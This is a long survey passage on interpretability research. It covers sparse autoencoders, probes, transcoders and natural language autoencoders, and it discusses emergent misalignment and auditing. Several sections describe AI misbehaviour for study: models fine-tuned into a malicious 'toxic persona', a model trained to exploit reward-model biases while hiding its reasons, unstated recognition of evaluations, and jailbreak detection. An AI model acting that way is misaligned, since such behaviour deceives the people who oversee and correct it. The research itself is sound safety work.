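In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about topics like health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank.

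To find out what had changed, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that made it most misaligned while leaving its answers coherent.

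The strongest of the ten was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and also on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by assigning it a persona. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model learns such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them because they make bad advice more likely. On this account, the model then shows the characters' other traits as well.

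The latent's activation also gave early warning. It rose substantially when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment on the test questions. The score rose when more of the data was bad.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened latents for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those related to safety and being an assistant. Steering previously well-behaved models with single latents produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, and a follow-up on open models is more useful than another result on GPT-4o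 because outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4o.

Much of this did not require an SAE. The same OpenAI researchers trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, and some of these models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or a similar character. Anyone who read that text could have guessed that personas were involved. A simple remedy, 35 steps of further training on secure code, almost eliminated the misalignment.

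A direction for misalignment does not require an SAE either. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes one from 50 pairs of answers by subtracting average activations, as Templeton and colleagues had done for other concepts. This takes far less work than training millions of latents. But the direction has no description, and the study acknowledges that it may also include differences in style or content between the two sets of answers. With the SAE latent, the ordinary text that activated it most strongly suggested the idea of a persona. Wang and colleagues reported from their own experience that SAEs had helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did. This fits the rest of the evidence, in which the SAE was most useful for suggesting hypotheses.

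They also admitted that this was a fairly easy case. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, a language model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was brief. They contrasted it with audits that must uncover unknown problems, citing the 2025 audit by Samuel Marks and others of a model with a hidden objective. An auditor who doesn't know what the fault is cannot rank latents by their effect on it.

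Wang and colleagues partially tested the harder case by ranking the latents again using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. An auditor who read those 100 might well have become suspicious, but the researchers did not know whether the second step, working out which latents cause misbehaviour, would succeed without questions that provoke it.

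## Tests against probes, prompts and random controls

OpenAI's researchers judged from experience that an SAE had helped them find the toxic persona faster. Other groups tested such judgements by comparing SAEs with simpler methods on the same task. In 2025 and 2026, SAEs did worse in most of these comparisons, though researchers still disagree about what the results mean.

### Detecting a known property

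If latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier that reads a few of them should need little data and ignore irrelevant detail. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one statement follows from another.

They took the last token's vector at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and trained ordinary probes on it. For the SAE probe, they passed the same vector through a Gemma Scope SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear classifier on those latents. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

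Someone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will probably find an advantage by luck. To prevent this, the researchers simulated a practitioner who picks one method for each dataset using validation data, before seeing the test score. They ran the simulation with five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, and again with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

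The researchers had expected SAEs to help under harder conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes had no average advantage in any of these settings. They also did worse when the test text differed in kind from the training text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. It did not activate on the French phrase, so its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

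In 2024 Trenton Bricken and co-workers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Their probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over several tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. But the ordinary probes still saw only the last token. The researchers therefore trained a probe that learns which tokens to weight:

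score = Σ_t softmax_t(x_t · q) × (x_t · v)

where x_t is the vector at token t, and q and v are learned. With this probe in the comparison, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers described a repeated pattern of promising SAE results that vanished once they found a strong baseline. They added that they had "really wanted SAEs to win".

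### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on a task with more practical importance. The task was to detect whether a user intends harm, even when the prompt contains a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. They trained on 4,046 prompts. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

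A linear probe on the residual stream scored about 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded information. The team trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original vectors. It scored only 0.002 lower on new prompts of the familiar kind, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts.

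The team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It planned to compare models before and after training, and to study reasoning models and models that others had deliberately made deceptive. Smith and colleagues based the decision on several things besides their own experiment, including negative results from other groups and the known flaws of SAEs. They were also troubled that the few clear successes came from niche or contrived tasks. They kept using SAEs for debugging, but suspected that the field had over-invested in them.

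Samuel Marks, who had used latents to remove a gender shortcut from a classifier, objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce better sparse probes, because the test also assumes that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. If harmful intent depends on a large mixture of concepts, a limit of 20 latents will hurt the probe's performance however good the latents are. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and discard irrelevant ones, as in his own experiment. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since done well on that task, which made his result less impressive.

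A DeepMind researcher replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. In the same discussion as Marks, a reader pointed out that the labels define harm as people see it. The model may use a slightly different concept, which the SAE could have captured correctly. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. The experiment is strong evidence that a linear probe is the better detector for this known harm, but weaker evidence about whether the latents match the model's concepts.

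### Editing without the reconstruction error

A fair steering test must change only what the researchers intend to change. Let h be the activation vector, z the latents' activations and D the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions. The SAE reconstructs h as c + Dz and leaves an error e = h − (c + Dz). If researchers change z to z′ and add the error back, they get

h′ = c + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

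Lamsiyah and colleagues call this an error-preserving edit. Subtracting a latent's contribution and clamping a latent at a fixed value are both special cases.

Take an SAE with one latent, whose direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let c be zero. If h = (2, 1, −1), the latent's activation is 2 and the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6, 0). Raising the activation to 4 with the edit gives (3.2, 2.6, −1). Using the new reconstruction on its own gives (2.4, 3.2, 0), which also erases the third entry. Any harm from that erasure would count against steering, even though poor reconstruction caused it.

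### Steering towards a described concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of controlling two Gemma 2 models. Each test used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and a language model wrote 144 training examples for each. The simplest competing method was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

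In the detection test, each method had to recognise the concept in new texts. In the steering test, the model had to include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it was zero if any rating was zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
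|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, which should have helped the SAEs, but the labels were often poor. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the training examples to choose each latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor labels caused most of the shortfall in detection. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

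Better labels did not improve steering, however. The linear probe had a similar weakness, with nearly the best detection score and the worst steering score in the table. A direction that separates two sets of texts well evidently does not always make a model produce such texts. Wu and colleagues still attributed the SAEs' poor results partly to the automated labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas.

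In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) ran Stack Exchange posts through Gemma 2 and matched latents to the tags that users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They discarded latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best matches. On AxBench's scale, these steered almost as well as LoRA but not as well as prompting. This shows that some latents steer well. But AxBench took its concepts from a general list of labelled latents, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the latents that looked most promising, so the two averages describe different kinds of latent.

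### Choosing the language of an answer

The task in the benchmark *CLaS-Bench* (2026) is to make a model answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. The benchmark uses no written descriptions of latents. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, so every target language gets 2,240 tests. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the relevance of the answers.

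The researchers applied difference-in-means to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. In the first, they averaged residual-stream vectors over 10 million tokens of each language and added the difference between the target and source averages to the model's activations. In the second, they averaged the SAE's latent activations instead, took the difference between those averages, and decoded the change while keeping the SAE's reconstruction error. The first method scored 84.5 on average and the second 42.3. Asking the model for the language scored about 67, and editing selected neurons scored 80.1.

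The gap varied widely by language. The residual method scored 97.6 and the SAE version 85.4 for Chinese, but 96.9 and 11.3 for Vietnamese. Neither worked for Tibetan, where asking in Tibetan scored highest, at 38.2.

Since the SAE version kept the error term, poor reconstruction cannot be the whole explanation. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the SAE may not be the cause either. The residual method worked best at layer 20 and the SAE method at layer 25, and SAEs existed for only some layers. Both methods used a strength of 5, but the residual method scaled its vector in the residual stream and the SAE method scaled its vector among the latents, so the two changes may have differed in size. The result is still a good reason to try the residual method first, and that method also needs far less compute.

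### A successful edit can use the wrong route

Even when an edit changes the model's answer, it may do so by a route the model does not normally use, as in the case from Makelov and co-workers described earlier. A vector with two entries is enough to show how this can happen.

Let the first entry be 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose that no later component reads it. Let the second entry be 0 on every normal input, and suppose that the model adds it to the score of some answer. A latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) then has an activation of 0.71 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so its label looks perfect. Removing the latent from h = (1, 0) gives

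h′ = (1, 0) − 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, −0.5)

The answer's score drops by 0.5 because the edit created a connection between the concept and the answer. Without the edit, the second entry is zero whether or not the concept is present, so the concept never affected the answer. A researcher could mistake the drop for evidence that the model was using the concept to produce the answer.

An SAE trained on this model would tend to learn (1, 0) instead, because the second entry never varies. Real decoder directions are less exact, and a small stray component can have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to it. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend several controls, such as edits of the same size in other directions and replacement values that occur in normal text. Even a well-controlled edit shows only the effect of that edit, so to explain the unedited model, researchers also have to test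 the connections that the explanation proposes.

### Random transformers and random dictionaries

Anthropic's test with shuffled weights had already suggested that readable latents may reflect the text more than the model's training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues then found that latents from trained and random transformers received similar automated scores for readability. As in the 2018 tests of saliency maps, a score that stays about the same when the model's weights are randomized cannot be evidence of what the model learned.

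Heap and colleagues first called their study *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then renamed it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), shifting the emphasis to the metrics. A defender of SAEs similarly argued in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that the result mainly shows how poor automated interpretation still is. This is a fair reply, because a transformer with random weights still turns different tokens into different vectors, and an SAE can find real structure in those vectors. But it also means that a high automated score for an SAE on a trained model is not evidence that the SAE has found anything the model learned.

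*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) randomised the SAE instead, fixing either the encoder's or the decoder's directions at random values and training the rest. Probes using five latents from these SAEs did only 3 to 8 percent worse than probes using five from fully trained ones. Replacing the language model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions did somewhat more damage than using a fully trained SAE's. A third version, whose random decoder directions could shift slightly during training, matched or sometimes beat ordinary ReLU SAEs on the same measure.

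The probing result is more worrying, because if random directions work nearly as well, good probing scores are weak evidence that the SAE has found the right directions. The third version is harder to interpret, because slightly adjusting the random directions may be enough to learn a lot. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.02 in size, so a random direction usually starts out nearly orthogonal to any given real feature. It can then gain a component of 0.6 along that feature while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point.

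### Two runs, two dictionaries

If an SAE finds the model's own features, retraining it from a different random start should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using SAEs of about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. The runs shared only 30 percent of their features. The problem appeared in three language models and with several SAE designs. TopK SAEs agreed less between runs than SAEs with the older L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's features are one useful way to divide up the activations and should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

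*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that activations may differ between runs even when the dictionaries look fairly stable. Two SAEs with similar directions could then activate different latents on the same sentence.

Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that six easily computed statistics from a single training run predict well which TopK latents will reappear in another run. The best predictor was crowding. Latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to recur than isolated ones. This may be partly an effect of how latents are matched between runs. If the second dictionary is crowded in the same region, it offers more candidates that could be similar enough to count as a match.

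### How one latent lost its words

Absorption makes even a stable latent unreliable. David Chanin and colleagues described this fault in 2024 in *A is for Absorption*. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give an unusually clear example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In one of these models, they followed the latents for the initial letter "a" and described each latent's direction as a mixture of directions from the largest SAE, which had separate directions for "a", "ab" and so on.

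| Dictionary size | Main parts of the latent's direction | Active on "ah" (%) | Active on "ab" (%) | Active on "ap" (%) | Active on "as" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 "a" + 0.11 "as" | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 0.92 "a" + 0.10 "ah" | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 2,048 | 0.85 "ab" + 0.36 "a" | 0 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 0.84 "ap" + 0.34 "a" | 0 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 "as" + 0.36 "a" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 78 |

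In the smallest dictionary, one latent is active on nearly all the inputs that begin with "a". In the larger one, the latent for "ab" contains some "a", as the "London" latent absorbed "city" in the earlier example. The general "a" latent is inactive on three-quarters of the inputs that begin with "ab".

The general latent recovered in the largest SAEs. The dip at intermediate sizes also disappeared when Peng, Kleinberg and Garg let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones. The main cause in this case seems to have been too strict a limit on active latents, which researchers can relax.

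### What larger dictionaries recover

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg use this recovery to support a more general defence of SAEs. They assume that the model's vectors really are sparse sums of fixed features, which they call atoms. Suppose p_i is the share of inputs on which atom i is active, with the most common atom first. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary with m latents and a low enough loss recovers every atom for which

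p_i ≥ C × (p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + …)

where C is a constant. The sum covers all the atoms that are too rare for a dictionary of this size. As m grows the sum shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more atoms and keeps those it already had.

Their intuition is that invented combinations are inefficient. Someone who sees a tree by a pavement every day could use a single word for the pair, but describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus another for "without pavement", so separate words are better. The argument fails if the two always occur together, so the proof requires every atom to occur sometimes without each of the others. A separate theorem covers general features that are always present when more specific ones are.

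The experiments support the theory's prediction that common features persist across dictionaries. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. With principal component analysis, the shared portion was usually zero and never exceeded 15 percent.

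These results do not contradict Paulo and Belrose. A dictionary with 131,000 latents contains many rare features, and the theory's guarantee covers only common ones. For example, if p_i is inversely proportional to the square of an atom's rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. A larger dictionary may therefore have more stable features but an even larger number of unstable ones. The main limitation is that the experiments used embedding models, which produce one vector per text, instead of the residual stream of a model that generates text. A random embedding model would also be a useful control, since patterns in the text could themselves make features persist.

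### Different tests favour different SAEs

SAEBench, the set of standard tests introduced earlier, measures several abilities separately, and the same SAE does not score best on all of them. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) reports five SAEBench measures for Matryoshka SAEs on a small Pythia model. Higher is better in every row.

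| Measure | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from absorption | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Variance explained | 72.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 | 87.8 |
| Classification with a few latents | 73.5 | 75.1 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| Effect of removing one class's latents on a probe for that class | 10.2 | 18.2 | 27.0 | 30.2 |
| Removing a misleading shortcut | 19.8 | 25.8 | 20.1 | 8.4 |

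Four of the measures favour 160 active latents, but removing a shortcut works best with 40 and worst with 160. Someone who chose an SAE by its reconstruction would pick the worst of the four SAEs for the kind of shortcut removal that Marks and colleagues had done.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues also replaced random tokens with "..." during training to try to break up the co-occurrences that cause absorption. At an L0 of 20, this raised the average score on Kantamneni and colleagues' eight tests with unfamiliar text by 1.5 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Probes trained on the original activations still did better.

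Some failures may come from training SAEs on single tokens. A token-level latent for backtracking in a model's reasoning may respond to the word "wait" itself, even in "Please wait by the entrance". In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained SAEs on the average activation over a whole passage. With the cue words removed, one of these SAEs still detected 66 percent of the backtracking, compared with under 5 percent for two token-level SAEs. Another version, trained to predict the neighbouring passage, was best at finding related documents.

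### Finding what nobody has labelled

Every comparison with probes so far began with a concept that researchers could name and label. In 2025 Kenny Peng and others argued that SAEs can be worth using to discover unknown concepts even if probes are better at detecting known ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues think the case for an SAE is strongest when researchers want to explore many questions with one set of features.

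Kantamneni and colleagues made two such discoveries. In a dataset of sentences that people had labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but often did not match the labels. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label in 25 percent of cases. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation separated human writing from ChatGPT's, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop.

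The researchers also made both discoveries with an ordinary probe, by looking at the sentences whose labels differed from its predictions and the tokens that activated it most. This weakens the claim that only an SAE could have found them. But a probe gives a single direction, which may mix several causes, while an SAE gives separate latents that often already have descriptions. The SAE also came first in both cases, and it is easier to find a simple method that reveals a flaw once the flaw is known.

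Marks thought the defence should not depend on discovery alone. He attributed only about 35 percent of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems nobody had anticipated. He expected more value from cases where people know what is wrong but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model that reports what a person believes may give the same answers on all the available data as one that reports the truth. A DeepMind researcher doubted that such cases would be common if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

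The harmful-intent study also contains some evidence that SAEs can help with discovery. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues then realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format before training the final probes, so the linear probe that beat the SAE was trained on data that the SAE had helped to clean. Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that a simpler method could have found the same flaw, but Smith and colleagues were unsure whether they would have noticed it with linear probes alone.

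## Neurons, transcoders and verbal descriptions as alternatives

A probe can only detect a property that someone has already named and labelled. Like SAEs, three other methods can find properties nobody has named, but they describe different parts of the model.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | One vector, usually from the residual stream | Active latents and their strengths | One small network per site |
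| Transcoder | The vector entering an MLP | Latents that together predict what the MLP adds | One small network per MLP |
| Natural language autoencoder | One residual-stream vector | A few short paragraphs of text | Two language models |
| Neurons | The vector entering an MLP | The MLP's own hidden units and their activations | None, except for writing descriptions |

### Transcoders

An SAE on the residual stream cannot show which component wrote a feature there, but a transcoder can show what one MLP wrote. As nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, explains, a transcoder usually takes the vector x that enters an MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output:

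MLP(x) ≈ c + Σ_i z_i d_i

The activations z_i come from the same kind of encoder as an SAE's. In the question about Poland, one latent might activate on "Poland" and a request for a capital, and add a representation of "Warsaw" to the output. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues argued for this design in 2024, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, they found that transcoders were at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as SAEs.

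Transcoders also make it easier to trace how one latent affects another. Suppose latent i in an early layer writes along d_i, and latent j in a later layer reads along w_j. Leaving aside layer normalisation, latent i's direct contribution to latent j's input is

z_i × (w_j · d_i)

The dot product comes from the weights, so only z_i changes with the input text. If the dot product is 0.5 and z_i is 3, latent i adds 1.5 to the input of latent j. When the path runs through an attention head, the head's OV matrix first transforms d_i, and the attention weight scales the result. A path through the original MLP can't be separated into fixed and input-dependent factors in this way, because the nonlinear functions of all its neurons lie in the middle of the path.

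### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic used this property to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent in its cross-layer transcoders reads from the stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The researchers replaced the MLPs with these latents, kept the attention weights from the original run, and added an error term for the part of the MLP outputs that the latents didn't reproduce. Every latent's input was then a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier latents and errors. An attribution graph shows the largest of these contributions for one prompt.

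When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through latents for Texas to the answer "Austin". Replacing the Texas latents with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This experiment is much stronger evidence than a graph alone, because it tests the intermediate step. But the researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

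A graph describes the replacement model, and a transcoder that predicts an MLP's output correctly may still compute it differently from the MLP. Because the attention weights are kept fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. nuppal tries to explain this in GPT-2 using separate transcoders for queries and keys, each with about 10 to 20 latents active per token.

Connections between latents are harder to interpret across all texts than for a single prompt. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* repeats an earlier finding that many of the weights between latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku joined pairs that were never active together in millions of tokens. The weights alone therefore show connections that the model never uses.

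### Turning a vector into text and back

Latents still need labels, and each label has to cover every text on which the latent is active. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. Their method, developed at Anthropic, writes a new description for every vector, and it learns as follows:

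1. The researchers save a residual-stream vector h from a middle or late layer and scale it to length one.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the model under study, gets a prompt that asks for a description. The vector h, suitably rescaled, takes the place of one token's vector in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the chosen one, reads only this text and outputs a vector ĥ.
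4. Both models train to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning because no gradient passes through a choice of words, and its reward is the negative of the reconstruction error. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several texts for the same vector. If one leads to an error of 0.5 and another to 0.3, training makes texts like the second more likely.

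Starting from plain copies of the model did not work. The verbaliser had never been given a vector from deep in the model in place of a token, so it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the vectors, and the reconstructor to produce the vectors from the lists. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the vectors, rising to 60 to 80 percent after reinforcement learning.

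A few hundred words can preserve a surprising amount of a vector. But the loss does not require the words to be true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the texts.

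Editing a description can also steer the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the residual stream. The edit succeeded about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

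### What the descriptions found in audits

Anthropic used the method while auditing Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is probably the most convincing case, since the descriptions led to a prediction that the researchers could check outside the model.

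In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbal descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this interpretation, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a task as a test without saying so. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered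 the percentage of flagged transcripts or left it unchanged.

These results support comparisons between sets of transcripts, but the rate of flagged transcripts is not the probability that the model thinks a task is a test. In one evaluation that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did. The descriptions did not refer to testing even at tokens right next to an explicit mention of it.

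### A direct comparison with SAEs

For a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model with a hidden objective from the 2025 audit by Samuel Marks and others. This was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One bias was to score recipes higher when they included chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide its reasons. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to discover that the model knew of the biases and was exploiting them.

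Agents that could talk to the model and read verbal descriptions found this root cause without access to training data. Adding an SAE did not reliably help in any of the setups. The SAE had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of a reward model's bias.

The comparison somewhat favoured the verbaliser. Both tools were trained on general text without the invented documents, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on them. An auditor with access to the model could also start from a copy, so the advantage is real, but it is little evidence of which method interprets a vector better. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models. When the agents could search the original training text alone, the descriptions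 gave no benefit, because a search for "reward model" found the documents almost at once.

### Plausible but false

The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records included the false statement that the passage referred to a particular chronicle. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, although the reconstructions kept improving.

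All these checks compare a description with the text the model had read. Statements about what the model suspects or plans, which auditors most want, cannot be checked this way. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may infer something plausible that the vector does not contain. An SAE latent can have a misleading label, but its activation is computed with only a dot product and a threshold. The starting examples add another risk because they were one model's guesses about another model's processing.

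Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions from natural language autoencoders as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less cautious. It is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but the error rates are too high to take that literally.

Cost also limits the method. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Describing each vector then requires generating about 500 tokens, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An SAE can process far more text for the same money.

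### The return to neurons

Neurons require no extra computation to extract, because the model already computes them. Interest in them revived in November 2025 with work from the research lab Transluce. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used gradients to trace circuits of neurons. For verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's choice. In their earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half the performance, though the models and methods differed.

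The neurons in most recent models differ from the ReLU neurons of the original transformer. Each has two input directions, g and u, and computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g · x is 4 and u · x is −1, the activation is about −3.9. A neuron can therefore have a large positive or large negative activation, and researchers call the two signs its poles. They often describe each pole separately because the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream at one pole and subtracts it at the other.

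In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence that led them away from neurons, much of which he had helped to find. In the car-and-dog circuit, he and Olah had supposed that the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. He had seen no other example of such storage and knows of none in print. If he is right, the most famous circuit cited as evidence for superposition does not support it.

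His account of the cat-and-car neuron is less convincing. He thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. But the images optimised for this neuron in *Zoom In* showed cat parts and car parts as separate things. A shared shape might explain how the neuron came to respond to both, even if the neuron doesn't respond to that shape now.

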